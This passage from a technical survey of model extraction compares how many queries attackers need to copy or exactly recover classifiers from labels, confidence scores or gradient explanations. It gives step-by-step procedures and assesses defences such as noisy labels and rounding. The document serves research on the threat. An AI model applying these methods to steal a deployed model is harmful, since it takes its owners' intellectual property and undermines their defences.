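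More classes make the search harder. Ten classes have up to 45 pairwise boundaries, and the Lowd-Meek attack does not apply even if each boundary is linear. On softmax models, adaptive retraining again did best, but line-search retraining was no better than uniform queries, possibly because its searches were divided among so many boundaries. With 100 queries per parameter, 100 times as many as for equation solving, every surrogate exceeded 99.9% agreement. This took 26,000 queries on average and 65,000 for the model of handwritten digits.

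For neural networks with 20 hidden units, adaptive and line-search retraining gained little over uniform queries. With 100 queries per parameter, the surrogates agreed with the target model on 99.16% of test inputs and 98.24% of uniformly sampled inputs.

| Target | With scores: queries and agreement | With labels: queries and agreement | Ratio of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary logistic regression | 41; 100% | 827; over 99% (adaptive retraining) | 20 |
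| Softmax regression | 260; 100% | 26,000; over 99.9% | 100 |
| Neural network, 20 hidden units | 5,410; over 99.9% | 108,200; 99.16% on test data | 20, at lower agreement |
| Support vector machine, RBF kernel | returns no scores | 2,050; over 99% | none |

Tramèr and colleagues state in their introduction that extracting multiclass regressions and neural networks from labels alone takes up to 100 times as many queries as extracting them with confidence scores. Their measurements support that figure for regression. For networks the measured ratio is 20, but the label-only surrogates still disagreed with their targets on about 0.8% of test inputs, against less than 0.1% with scores. The ratio at equal agreement must therefore be larger than 20, by an amount the experiment does not show. The softmax figure may be too high, because it uses a budget of 100 queries per parameter, at which every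 model passed 99.9% agreement, and some may have passed it sooner.

### Extraction as active learning

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. In 2020 Chandrasekaran and colleagues treated model extraction as a form of active learning called query synthesis, in which the learner may invent any input instead of picking from a fixed pool. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022) summarise the framework in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*. An attack's query complexity q(ε, δ) is the number of queries it needs to produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a surrogate whose error is at most ε. The error here is the rate of disagreement, which is one minus the label agreement.

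The simplest case is a halfspace, the set of inputs on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose the boundary passes through the origin and the inputs are spread equally in all directions. Two halfspaces whose weight vectors form an angle θ then disagree on a share θ/π of inputs. To bring disagreement down to ε, the attacker must fix the direction of the weight vector to within an angle of πε. In d dimensions there are on the order of (1/ε)^(d−1) directions that far apart, and one label can at best halve the number still possible. The attacker therefore needs roughly

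(d − 1) · log₂(1/ε)

labels, give or take a constant number per dimension. Line searches come close to this. They need a few extra halvings per direction, because the small errors in the separate crossings add up.

An attacker who only receives labels for random inputs needs on the order of d/ε labels because, as the two-feature example showed, random inputs expose mistakes more rarely as the surrogate improves. With 100 features and 1% disagreement, the formulas give about 660 labels for the searching attacker and 10,000 for the one using random inputs. At 0.1% disagreement, they give about 990 and 100,000. Reducing the error tenfold therefore requires about three more labels per feature with searching, and ten times as many labels in total with random inputs.

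Tramèr and colleagues' logistic models had 41 parameters on average, and labels can determine 40 of them. The formula gives about 270 labels for 1% disagreement, a third of the number adaptive retraining used. The models' features were not spread equally in all directions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that label-only attacks on linear models have limited room to improve. No comparable formula covers neural networks, whose boundaries can be confined to small regions that are hard to find, such as the box Jagielski and colleagues constructed.

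### What randomised labels add

A service can occasionally return a wrong label to mislead an attacker. One wrong label early in a line search confines the rest of the search to the wrong half of the interval. According to Sanyal and colleagues, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that such defences do not prevent extraction as long as the model remains reasonably accurate.

Repetition is the simplest remedy. If each answer is wrong with probability ρ below one half, independently of the others, the attacker can send every input n times and keep the more frequent label. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the luck in repeated trials, all q majority votes are correct with probability at least 1 − δ if

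n ≥ ln(q/δ) / ( 2 · (½ − ρ)² )

If 10% of labels are wrong and the attacker accepts a 5% risk of failure, repeating each of the example's 23 queries 20 times is enough, for a total of 460 queries. If 40% of labels are wrong, the total rises to about 7,000, but a service with that error rate would also give its customers wrong labels.

When labels are noisy, a search that weighs all the answers together needs fewer queries than one that repeats every query. A label that is wrong 10% of the time still carries 0.53 bits, so the minimum number of queries from the counting argument less than doubles. A label that is wrong 40% of the time carries 0.03 bits, which raises the minimum about 34-fold. If the service always returns the same wrong label for the same input, repeating a query doesn't help, and the attacker has to query slightly different inputs instead.

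Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, measured the effect on spiking networks, which pass pulses between their units. Their networks drew the input pulses at random, so the same picture could get different labels. On random inputs, surrogates agreed with these targets 38% less often than with conventional networks. Most of that gap came from noise in the targets' answers. On random inputs to the digit classifier, a single answer matched the target's own most frequent label only 63.6% of the time, and no surrogate can agree with single answers more often than that. Correcting for this limit reduced the gap to 8%.

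Moshruba and Parsa also tested an attacker who sent each picture five times and took the majority label, so a budget of 102,400 queries covered only 20,480 different pictures. Even so, inputs altered on the surrogate to force a chosen wrong class fooled the spiking digit classifier as often as the conventional one. Randomness of this kind forces an attacker to send several times as many queries but does not stop the attack.

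### Exact recovery of ReLU networks from labels

Retraining stalled on neural networks because it does not use their structure. Attacks that exploit the structure of ReLU networks can recover the parameters, even from labels, though this takes far more resources. Confidence scores let the attacker find the kinks where a hidden unit switches on or off, but labels don't reveal a kink in the middle of a class because the label is the same on both sides.

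*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) uses the shape of the decision boundary. As long as no unit switches, the logits are linear in the input, so the boundary between two classes is flat. The boundary bends where it crosses a unit's switching surface, and an attacker can detect these bends from labels alone.

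With two features, the geometry is easy to picture. The decision boundary is a broken line, and a unit in the first layer switches along a straight line. Every bend that this unit causes is a point on its line, so two such bends determine the line and with it the unit's weights, up to a common factor. With d features the attack goes through the same steps:

1. Bisect between two inputs with different labels to find a point on the boundary, then find a second point nearby.
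2. Follow the line through both points until it leaves the boundary. The boundary has bent there.
3. Measure the direction of the flat piece on each side of the bend, by stepping along one feature and bisecting back to the boundary along another, for every feature in turn.
4. Compute where the two flat pieces meet. The result is a flat set of d − 2 dimensions that lies inside the unit's switching surface, which has d − 1.
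5. Find another bend from the same unit and combine the two sets, which supplies the missing dimension.

The attacker tests whether two bends belong to the same unit by checking whether their sets fit into a common surface of d − 1 dimensions. With many features, sets from different units almost never fit into one. The attack then continues layer by layer, as it does with scores. Deeper layers need more bends because about half the units in the previous layer are off at any given point, and the attacker learns nothing there about the weights attached to those units.

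As with scores, the attacker still has to find the sign of each unit's weights, which determines the side of the bend on which the unit is active. Carlini and colleagues find it by walking along the boundary away from the bend in both directions. On the active side, changes in the unit's output reach later layers, so units there tend to switch sooner and the next bend tends to be nearer. Because this tendency is weak, the attacker needs many comparisons, about 1,000 for 99% confidence if each is right 55% of the time.

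This 2024 attack by Carlini and colleagues targeted a much larger network than the earlier label-only attack of the same year, which had to try all combinations of signs and had handled at most four hidden units. The target network had 832 hidden units in four layers and 935,370 parameters, and was trained to classify small colour photographs. The demonstration was incomplete because they read the directions of the boundary from the network itself instead of measuring them with queries, assumed perfect knowledge of the earlier layers, and left out the time needed to sort bends by unit. They report no total number of queries. The deeper layers needed millions of bends, and at the number of queries per bend that later studies measured, finding one million bends on pictures with 3,072 values would take between 300 billion and a trillion queries.

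*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) made the sorting much faster and counted real queries. The target network had 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 units. The attack recovered the first layer with 21 million queries, the second with 1.8 billion, and 26 of the 64 units in the third with 4.9 billion, in each case without the signs. It also recovered the two convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, with 2.1 billion queries. That is about 13 times the 164 million that an earlier attack with access to the raw outputs used on a network of the same design, although the label-only attack recovered the parameters more precisely.

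The first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks came in September 2026, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. It finds the signs without any further queries. On its active side, a unit contributes to the direction of the boundary, so the boundary's perpendicular tends to line up more strongly with the unit's weights, or with their opposite, than on the inactive side. Comparing the two sides at 50 bends per unit gave the right sign for 506 of 510 units in a larger test network. The walking method got 337 right from the same bends. The full attack then recovered four networks with 784 inputs:

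| Trained on | Hidden layers of 16 units | Queries | Label agreement on random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.48% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.00% |
| MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.74% |

Nearly all the queries went into collecting bends, at about 265,000 queries per bend. The smaller networks have 13,546 parameters, so the attack used about 390,000 queries per parameter. Exact recovery from scores took at most 334 per parameter on small networks with two or three hidden layers. The networks differ too much for a precise ratio, but using labels alone took thousands of times as many queries here, far more than the factor of 13 estimated from LeNet-5. Adding two layers, with only 544 more parameters, multiplied the query count by 20.

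The agreement figures come from 100,000 inputs of Gaussian noise, not from pictures of digits or clothes. The attack also left out units active on at most 1% of such noise. Some of those units may respond to real pictures, so agreement on test pictures could be lower than the figures in the table.

Depth raises a more basic problem. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, trained 20-layer networks and found units that almost never switch. The probability of switching fell exponentially with depth. The attack finds bends for a unit in proportion to how often it switches, so it cannot practically find them for a unit that switches for one input in a billion. Missing a unit that is always off does no harm because it contributes nothing, but a unit that is always on affects every later layer, and missing just one introduces errors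 that can stop the attack. Carlini and colleagues' claim of a polynomial number of queries thus depends on an assumption that deep trained networks can violate.

Ito and colleagues' remedy works because a unit that is always on behaves as a linear function, so its weights merge with those of the next layer. The attacker can recover the combined weights from bends that the next layer causes. The resulting surrogate gives the same labels as the target as long as the unit stays on, which covers almost all inputs.

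All these attacks assume a ReLU network, exact arithmetic and permission to query any real-valued input. Most also assume a known architecture, but the method in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* recovers it for convolutional networks, from labels as well as from raw outputs. It uses a few additional queries and infers the size and spacing of the filters from the pattern of zeros in the recovered weights. Removing the need for real-valued inputs is harder. If a service accepts only images with 256 levels per pixel, a bisection along one pixel ends after eight halvings, which is far too few to measure the direction of a flat piece of the boundary.

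## Copying deep networks with labels or with scores

Recovering small deep networks exactly from labels took about 390,000 queries per parameter, and Ito and colleagues showed that the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with depth. Commercial image classifiers have millions of parameters, accept only ordinary pictures and rarely come with a description of their architecture. An attacker therefore usually trains a surrogate on the classifier's answers instead of trying to recover its parameters, much as one would train any classifier on labelled examples.

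Copying a deep network can take far fewer queries than the network has parameters. Jagielski and colleagues copied a network with 193 million parameters, trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They queried it with about 1.3 million pictures from ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 classes, or about one query for every 150 parameters. The surrogate's agreement with the target reached 96.2%, counting the five most likely classes for each picture. A network of the same design trained on ImageNet's own labels, without any queries, reached 95.1%. Two classifiers that do the same task well agree on most inputs even if neither is a copy, so the queries account for only about one percentage point of the agreement.

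Surrogate training is not guaranteed to succeed. Jagielski and colleagues cite a theorem by Das and colleagues showing that gradient descent and similar methods need exponentially more examples as depth increases to learn deep networks with random weights. Trained networks are evidently easier to imitate. But even an attacker with the weights of both networks could not, in general, efficiently check that they agree on every input, because that problem is NP-hard.

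### The loss for each kind of answer

Training adjusts the surrogate's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the target's answers. Let pₖ be the target's score for class k, qₖ the surrogate's score, and t the class that the target predicts. The usual loss is cross-entropy. With labels it is

loss = −ln q_t

and with full scores it is

loss = −Σ pₖ · ln qₖ, summed over all classes k

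The first formula is the second with p_t set to 1 and every other score set to 0. Some attacks minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead. It differs from cross-entropy only by a term that does not depend on the surrogate, so the training is the same.

Suppose the target gives a picture 70% for cat, 25% for dog and 5% for frog, while the surrogate gives 70% for cat, 5% for dog and 25% for frog. The loss on the label is 0.36, and training reduces it by raising the surrogate's score for cat towards 100%. The loss on the scores is 1.07, and it would fall to its minimum, 0.75, if the surrogate swapped its scores for dog and frog. The surrogate therefore learns from the scores that this cat looks more like a dog than a frog, and that the picture is not far from the boundary between cats and dogs.

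Scores add little when the target is nearly certain. If it gives 99.90% for cat, 0.09% for dog and 0.01% for frog, the two losses push the surrogate in almost the same direction. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, point out that modern deep networks tend to be overconfident in this way. Their remedy is temperature scaling, which flattens the scores before training:

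pₖ′ = pₖ^(1/τ) / Σ pⱼ^(1/τ)

With a temperature τ of 10, the scores in the example become 52.8%, 26.2% and 21.0%, and the difference between dog and frog matters again. The attacker can compute these new scores from the returned scores alone. Zhu and colleagues present this rescaling as new to black-box extraction, but Jagielski and colleagues had already applied the same formula with τ = 1.5.

Zhu and colleagues tested higher temperatures on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With 50,000 queries, the older attack Knockoff Nets, trained on unmodified scores, produced a surrogate with 91.56% accuracy. A version that added little more than a temperature of 100 reached 94.11%, close to the target's 94.97%. The method requires the service to report small scores precisely enough to preserve their differences. If the service rounded to two decimals, it would return 1.00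 for cat and 0.00 for both dog and frog in the nearly certain example, and no temperature could recover the difference between the dog and frog scores.

### Measured differences at the same budget

In Knockoff Nets, an attack introduced by Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz in 2019, the attacker queries the target with public pictures unrelated to its task and trains a surrogate on the answers. The attack remains a common baseline. Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues ran it in *HODA* (2022) with labels and with full scores, using 50,000 queries each time. Their targets were ResNet-18 networks, which are standard 18-layer image classifiers, and the surrogates had the same architecture and training settings. They also ran a Jacobian-based attack, a 2017 method that starts from a few real pictures and alters their pixels in the directions that most change the surrogate's prediction.

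| Target | Pictures queried | Agreement with labels | Agreement with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 67.98% | 81.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 72.43% | 80.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | Altered seed pictures | 34.86% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 24.72% | 54.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 34.58% | 64.90% |
| CIFAR-100 | Altered seed pictures | 8.91% | 16.90% |

With Knockoff Nets, scores added 8 to 13 percentage points for the ten-class target and about 30 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. A label from 100 classes carries at most 6.6 bits, while the score vector holds 99 independent numbers. The unrelated pictures probably widen the gap further. When a picture fits none of the classes, the classifier must still pick one, so the label conveys little, but the scores still show how much the picture resembles each class.

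Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers and found that every paper comparing labels with scores got better surrogates from scores. Their own 180 attack configurations use only labels, so the evidence on scores comes from earlier results they collected for CIFAR-10. Atli and colleagues used 100,000 queries on unrelated pictures and reached 88.2% accuracy with scores and 53.6% with labels. At 10,000 queries, one attack that selects its queries reached 77.3% agreement with scores and 64.2% with labels. Another, which reconstructs pictures resembling the target's training data, had a much smaller gap, with 77.8% for scores and 75.4% for labels.

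Using labels, the attack that selects its queries reached 78.4% agreement after 30,000 queries, slightly more than it reached using scores after 10,000. On this target, scores therefore reduced the number of queries needed for the same agreement by at most a factor of three, although they added 13 points of agreement at the fixed budget.

Comparing results from different studies can completely hide the advantage of scores. Jagielski and colleagues trained surrogates from scratch on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images with confidence scores and got 87.4% agreement with the target. Oliynyk and colleagues got 88.5% agreement with a different target from 5,000 labels, because their surrogates had already been trained on ImageNet.

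A service can reveal less by returning only the highest scores. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on the Instagram-trained target by keeping only the five highest of its 1,000 scores. With 130,000 queries, the larger of their two surrogates had 86.7% agreement on the five most likely classes, compared with 86.4% when it was given every score. With 1.3 million queries, the figures were 95.9% and 96.2%. The five highest scores evidently contain nearly all the information useful to the attacker.

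### Choosing which inputs to query

An attacker with a large pool of pictures can choose which ones to send. ActiveThief, an attack from 2020, chooses them in rounds, as adaptive retraining does. Its uncertainty rule picks the pictures on which the current surrogate's scores have the highest entropy:

H = −Σ qₖ · log₂ qₖ

The entropy is zero if the surrogate assigns all the probability to one class and 3.3 bits if it assigns equal probability to ten classes. Pictures with high entropy often resemble each other, so a batch of them can contain many near-duplicates. The diversity rule, k-centre, instead picks pictures whose predictions are farthest from those of the pictures already chosen.

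Jindal, Goyal and colleagues, in *Army of Thieves*, replaced the single surrogate with five networks of different designs. The method selects pictures either by the entropy of the five networks' average scores or by how much their labels disagree. If four networks predict ship and one predicts truck, the entropy of the votes is 0.72 bits, and if all five predict ship, it is zero. Jindal and colleagues drew 30,000 queries from ImageNet and used only the target's labels. Of their four targets, one classifies a wider range of objects (Caltech-256) and another classifies 200 species of birds (CUBS-200).

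| Target | One surrogate, random queries | One surrogate, entropy | One surrogate, k-centre | Five surrogates, entropy | Five surrogates, with k-centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.88% | 75.26% | 75.71% | 82.97% | 82.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.78% | 40.80% | 42.77% | 49.90% | 50.44% |
| Caltech-256 | 61.17% | 56.28% | 61.19% | 64.92% | 69.65% |
| CUBS-200 | 36.90% | 32.05% | 37.68% | 41.68% | 50.17% |

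With one surrogate, random queries beat the uncertainty rule on all four targets and roughly matched k-centre. The five surrogates did better, but Jindal and colleagues did not test them with random queries, so the gain may come from the networks rather than the selection. One of the five, an EfficientNet, alone reached 87.12% agreement on CIFAR-10, more than the majority vote of all five. The clearest sign that selection helps is the rise from about 42% to 50% on the birds when they added k-centre. The bird species differ only in small details, so a varied set of queries may matter more there.

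Oliynyk and colleagues found a larger benefit from selecting queries by uncertainty at medium budgets. They drew label-only queries from a pool of 45,000 artificial pictures and compared selected with random queries against three CIFAR-10 targets. At 1,000 and 5,000 queries, selection changed agreement by between −2 and +3 points. They suggest that a surrogate trained on so few labels cannot yet identify informative pictures. At 10,000 queries, selection added 3 to 5 points. Against one target, 10,000 selected queries gave 78.6% agreement, while all 45,000 pictures gave 77.3%, so selection reduced the number of queries by more than three quarters. Random variation between runs may explain part of that reduction, since agreement in one series without selection fell from 70.6% to 69.2% when the budget rose from 10,000 to 20,000 queries.

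Selecting the query images helps much less when scores are available and the query budget is larger. Zhu and colleagues selected 100,000 ImageNet pictures whose class names most closely matched the target's. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.37 points over a random selection.

An attacker can save more queries by also training on pictures it does not query. MixMatch, a semi-supervised training method, predicts labels for these pictures and trains on them along with the answers to the queries. Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the CIFAR-10 training pictures without their true labels and let it query 250 of them. MixMatch reached 88.8% agreement. Ordinary training reached 53.6% with the same 250 answers and 87.4% with 4,000, so using the unqueried pictures cut the number of queries at least sixteenfold.

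### Extraction without real inputs

In data-free extraction, the attacker has no suitable pictures and trains a second network, the generator, to make them. Data-Free Model Extraction (DFME), which Truong and colleagues published in 2021, is still a standard baseline, and the defence study *MISLEADER* (2025) includes it among its test attacks. The generator looks for pictures on which surrogate and target disagree, because those are the ones from which the surrogate has most to learn. Each round goes as follows:

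1. The generator turns random numbers into a picture x.
2. The attacker queries x and measures the disagreement D(x), a distance between the two models' scores.
3. The attacker moves x a small distance ε in a random direction u, queries the new picture and measures the disagreement again.
4. The change in disagreement gives an estimate of its gradient, which shows how to alter the pixels to increase the disagreement.
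5. The attacker adjusts the generator accordingly, makes new pictures, queries them and trains the surrogate to reduce the disagreement.

The estimate in step 4, for a picture with d pixel values and a direction u of length 1, is

∇D(x) ≈ d · ( D(x + εu) − D(x) ) / ε · u

The gradient estimate approaches the true gradient when averaged over many directions. Each direction gives only one number, while the gradient for a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 entries. Measuring every entry would take 3,073 queries, so 20 million queries would be enough for only about 6,500 complete gradients. The attack therefore uses rough estimates from a few directions and needs many rounds. A service that returns gradient explanations provides the gradient directly, which the MEGEX attack exploits.

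Sanyal and colleagues report that DFME reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries to a target whose own accuracy was 95.5%. Zhu and colleagues ran it with the same number of queries and got only 40.6% against one target and 31.2% against another. Training a generator against a surrogate that keeps changing is unstable, and the outcome may depend heavily on the settings.

The gradient estimate fails when the target returns only labels. If a small step lowers the target's score for cat from 0.612 to 0.611, the difference reveals the slope in that direction. But the label is cat both times, so the slope estimated from labels is zero. If the decision boundary lies between the two pictures, the label changes, and dividing that change by a tiny ε gives an enormous slope that is just as useless.

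Sanyal and colleagues get around this by never estimating the target's gradient. They train the generator to satisfy two other goals. A discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated pictures from a collection of example pictures, pushes the generator to imitate the examples. These can be unrelated photographs or even grey-scale pictures of random shapes. The second goal is to cover all classes evenly. For each batch, the attacker averages the surrogate's scores for every class j to get αⱼ and minimises

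Σ αⱼ · ln αⱼ

With ten classes, the class-balancing sum is 0 if every picture falls into one class and −2.3 if the classes are equally common. The attacker uses the surrogate in place of the target here and, because they own it, can compute its gradient without querying the target. The attacker then trains the generator and surrogate in turn until the query budget runs out. The class-balancing goal alone added about 6 points of accuracy.

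The attack reached 84.51% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 8 million label-only queries and random shapes as examples, compared with 95.59% for the target. An earlier label-only attack had reached 50.18% on a comparable target with 4 billion queries. Sanyal and colleagues' version that used scores reached 91.24% with 20 million queries. Accuracy with labels had stopped rising by 8 million queries, so most of the 6.7-point gap probably comes from the type of answer rather than the number of queries. When the examples were more realistic, drawn from 40 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes, labels gave 92.06% and scores 93.96%, a gap of only 1.9 points.

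Later label-only attacks also avoid estimating the target's gradient or try to extract more information from each answer. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes DFHL-RS, which generates images near the decision boundary and reuses them to save queries, and DisGUIDE, which looks for inputs on which the surrogates' outputs differ.

### Queries from diffusion models

A generator that starts from random noise wastes its first queries on pictures that don't resemble real images. In *DiMEx*, Thesia and Suthar (2026) call this the cold-start problem and avoid it with a diffusion model, an image generator already trained on a vast collection of pictures. Their attack searches the diffusion model's internal representation for useful queries. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it reached 52.1% agreement with 2,000 queries, over 16% better than earlier generators.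 Real pictures still work much better, as Jagielski and colleagues reached 96.4% with 250 queries using MixMatch and the SVHN training pictures.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, use a simpler procedure. They ask a diffusion model for "a photo of a" followed by each class name, produce 200,000 pictures and train the surrogate on them, with the class names as labels. Only then do they query the target, with a small sample of the same pictures, and continue training on its answers. With 5,000 queries against a CIFAR-10 target of 93.9% accuracy, the results were:

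| Attack | Accuracy with labels | Accuracy with scores |
|---|---|---|
| Five earlier data-free attacks | 10.5–12.6% | 10.7–13.4% |
| Shi and colleagues | 81.5% | 88.8% |

Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so the earlier attacks had learned almost nothing. They were designed to use millions of queries, and 5,000 are too few for the generator to produce recognisable images.

However, Shi and colleagues report that the surrogate was already 80.6% accurate before the first query, so the 5,000 labels added about one point and the 5,000 scores about eight. The attack is data-free only in the sense that the attacker holds no real pictures. It still requires the class names and a diffusion model trained on real pictures of things like cats and ships. A surrogate trained this way may do the target's task well without reproducing its mistakes, and accuracy does not measure whether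 it reproduces them.

The seven-point gap looks very different when expressed as the number of queries needed for the same accuracy. What appears to be the label-only version reached only 87.9% after 200,000 queries, less than 5,000 scores achieved. That would make a score worth more than 40 labels, compared with at most three in the attack that selected its queries. The ratio is so large partly because more queries barely raise accuracy in this range. Another of the paper's tests gives reason for caution. On a set of ImageNet pictures, 30 queries gave 73.6% with labels and 83.6% with scores. Thirty answers seem too few to produce a ten-point difference, so the two versions may have differed in more than the kind of answer.

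Oliynyk and colleagues also queried with diffusion-generated pictures, using only labels. Their copy agreed with the target 68.2% of the time after 1,000 queries and 78.6% after 10,000. The target's accuracy was 93.6%. Earlier label-only attacks with generated pictures had needed millions of queries for comparable accuracy.

An attacker who can use public photographs may not need generated pictures. Zhu and colleagues' attack, using 100,000 ImageNet pictures and full confidence scores, reached 94.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This was within a percentage point of the target's own accuracy and took 1/200 of DFME's query budget.

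### What limits agreement

Beyond some point, more queries no longer improve agreement. In Jagielski and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST experiments, randomness in training limited agreement to about 93.4%. Giving the surrogate the same random starting parameters and order of examples as the target raised this only to 93.7%, because graphics processors add numbers in varying order and training amplifies the tiny differences that result. On adversarial examples, which are images altered to mislead the target, agreement was 73.6% with the same random choices and 67.1% with different ones.

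Oliynyk and colleagues found that the disagreements are concentrated on the target's mistakes. After 45,000 queries on CIFAR-10 training pictures, surrogates repeated 95% to 98% of the target's correct predictions but only 21% to 51% of its wrong ones. If the target has accuracy a, and the surrogate repeats a share r of its correct predictions and a share w of its mistakes, then

agreement = a · r + (1 − a) · w

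For one target, a was 93.61%, r was 98.44% and w was 21.13%, which gives 93.5%. That surrogate was more accurate than the model it copied, at 96.67%. The choice of queries probably contributed to this, because a network makes few mistakes on the pictures it was trained on, so one can learn little from its labels for them about its mistakes on other pictures.

Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the target's accuracy limits agreement. This is well supported as a tendency, since a target that makes fewer mistakes has less behaviour that is hard to copy, but agreement can exceed the target's accuracy. One of their surrogates reached 91.95% agreement with a target of 91.76% accuracy, and the Fashion-MNIST surrogates reached 93.4% agreement with a target of about 90% accuracy.

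When a target's outputs are random, no surrogate can match its individual answers more often than the target's own most frequent label for each input does. For the spiking networks that Moshruba and Parsa tested, this limit on test images was 99.7% for MNIST, 95.9% for Fashion-MNIST and 80.9% for CIFAR-10.

The surrogates in that study stopped well below these limits. On CIFAR-10, with 102,400 label-only queries made by altering 100 real pictures, they reached 27% to 38% agreement with the spiking network and at most 31% with a conventional one. On MNIST, the standard version of the attack peaked at 89.6% agreement with the spiking network after 12,800 queries and then fell to 85.9%, while agreement with the conventional network rose to 96.3%. Moshruba and Parsa attribute the fall to wrong labels accumulating as the altered pictures moved further from real digits. They found that majority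 voting over five repeats of each picture prevented the fall, but agreement still ended at about 90%, and they could not explain the remaining gap.

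## Extraction from gradient explanations

A gradient explanation of a CIFAR-10 image gives the attacker 3,072 numbers in addition to the usual output, which contains at most nine independent scores. These numbers describe how the output changes when the image changes slightly. An attacker who receives only scores has to query the changed images as well to learn this.

### One answer for a logistic model

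In a logistic model, the gradient of the score p is a multiple of the weight vector:

∇p = p(1 − p) · w

In the two-feature example, a query at (0, 0) returns a score of 0.622 and a gradient of (0.470, −0.235). The attacker divides the gradient by 0.622 × 0.378 = 0.235 to get the weights, (2, −1). Both features are zero at this point, so the constant equals the log-odds of the score, 0.5. This method recovers all three parameters with one query, compared with three queries using scores alone and 23 using line searches on labels.

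Rounding to two decimals does little harm here, since a score of 0.62 and a gradient of (0.47, −0.24) still give a surrogate with 99.7% uniform agreement. But the factor p(1 − p) shrinks the gradient when the score is near 0 or 1, so the attacker should query where the target is uncertain. At a score of 0.999, the gradient is only (0.002, −0.001), which a service that rounds to two decimals would return as zeros.

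A gradient also helps an attacker who otherwise sees only labels. In a linear model, the gradient is parallel to the weight vector, so the attacker knows the boundary's orientation and only has to find its position. One line search of about ten queries finds that position to within a thousandth of the search range, whether the model has two features or 784. Without the gradient, the attacker needs a line search for every feature.

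When a model has several classes, the number of queries needed to extract it depends on how many gradients the service returns per query. In softmax regression, the gradient of ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) is wᵢ − wⱼ, so an answer containing the gradients of all the scores is enough to predict the model's label for any input. Extracting the five-class census model then takes one query, compared with at least 106 using scores. It takes four queries if each answer contains the gradient of only one score, as a heat map for the predicted class does.

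### Recovering a network with one hidden layer

Milli and colleagues extended the idea to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The output of such a network is a weighted sum of its h hidden units, so its gradient at an input is the sum of the active units' weight vectors, each multiplied by that unit's output weight. The gradient stays constant until a unit switches on or off, then changes by that unit's contribution.

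A network with two hidden units shows the procedure. Its output is 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the attacker varies x₁ while holding x₂ at 1:

| x₁ | Gradient |
|---|---|
| below −1 | (0, 0) |
| between −1 and 1 | (2, 2) |
| above 1 | (1, 3) |

The attacker compares the gradients at the two ends and the midpoint of a long segment, then repeatedly halves the leftmost part whose ends have different gradients. Once the interval is short enough to contain a single change, the difference between the gradients at its ends is one unit's contribution. The attacker then resumes the search to the right of that interval. In this example, the search finds the differences (2, 2) and (−1, 1).

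These differences do not show which side each unit is active on, so each recovered vector z leaves two candidate terms, max(0, z·x) and max(0, −z·x), each with a coefficient of 1, 0 or −1. The attacker queries the output at h points within one region of constant gradient and at the h opposite points −x, then solves 2h linear equations for the coefficients. In the example, the outputs at (1, 0), (2, 1), (−1, 0) and (−2, −1) are 1, 5, 0 and 0. The only solution is max(0, 2x₁ + 2x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂), which is the target.

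Milli and colleagues proved that on the order of

h · log(h/δ)

queries recover the network exactly with probability at least 1 − δ, and that the algorithm detects its own failures. The number of input features does not appear in the bound. The logarithm comes from the halvings, which must be fine enough to separate neighbouring changes.

An attacker who sees only output values can run the same algorithm by estimating each gradient from d extra queries, one small step along each feature, which multiplies the bound by d. With 784 pixels, 100 hidden units and 40 halvings per unit, the attack would take about 4,000 gradients, or about 3 million output values. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of gradients, because the later attack by Jagielski and colleagues, at about twelve queries per parameter, would need roughly 950,000 values for a network of this size. That attack saves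 queries by intersecting lines instead of halving intervals, and an attacker with gradients could do the same.

The proof assumes that the hidden units have no bias terms, that the gradients are exact and that the units' weight vectors are linearly independent. Linear independence means the network can have at most as many hidden units as input features. It also prevents the units' contributions from cancelling, so the search cannot miss a change in the gradient. This assumption excludes the example of Chen, Klivans and Meka, in which three units cancel everywhere outside a short interval. Milli and colleagues left open whether the result extends to deeper networks.

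Rounding can defeat exact attacks on scores, but it barely affects returned gradients. If the service rounds gradients to five decimal places, each entry is off by at most 0.000005. A service that rounds its scores to prevent exact recovery therefore gains little if it also returns precise gradients.

### Measured savings on image classifiers

For networks of any design, Milli and colleagues trained a surrogate to match both the target's outputs and its gradients. With f the target's output and g the surrogate's, the loss for a picture x is

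loss = ‖∇f(x) − ∇g(x)‖² + λ · (cross-entropy between f(x) and g(x))

where λ sets the weight of the outputs. The attacker drew queries from 10,000 pictures of the same collection as the target's training data and used the target's architecture.

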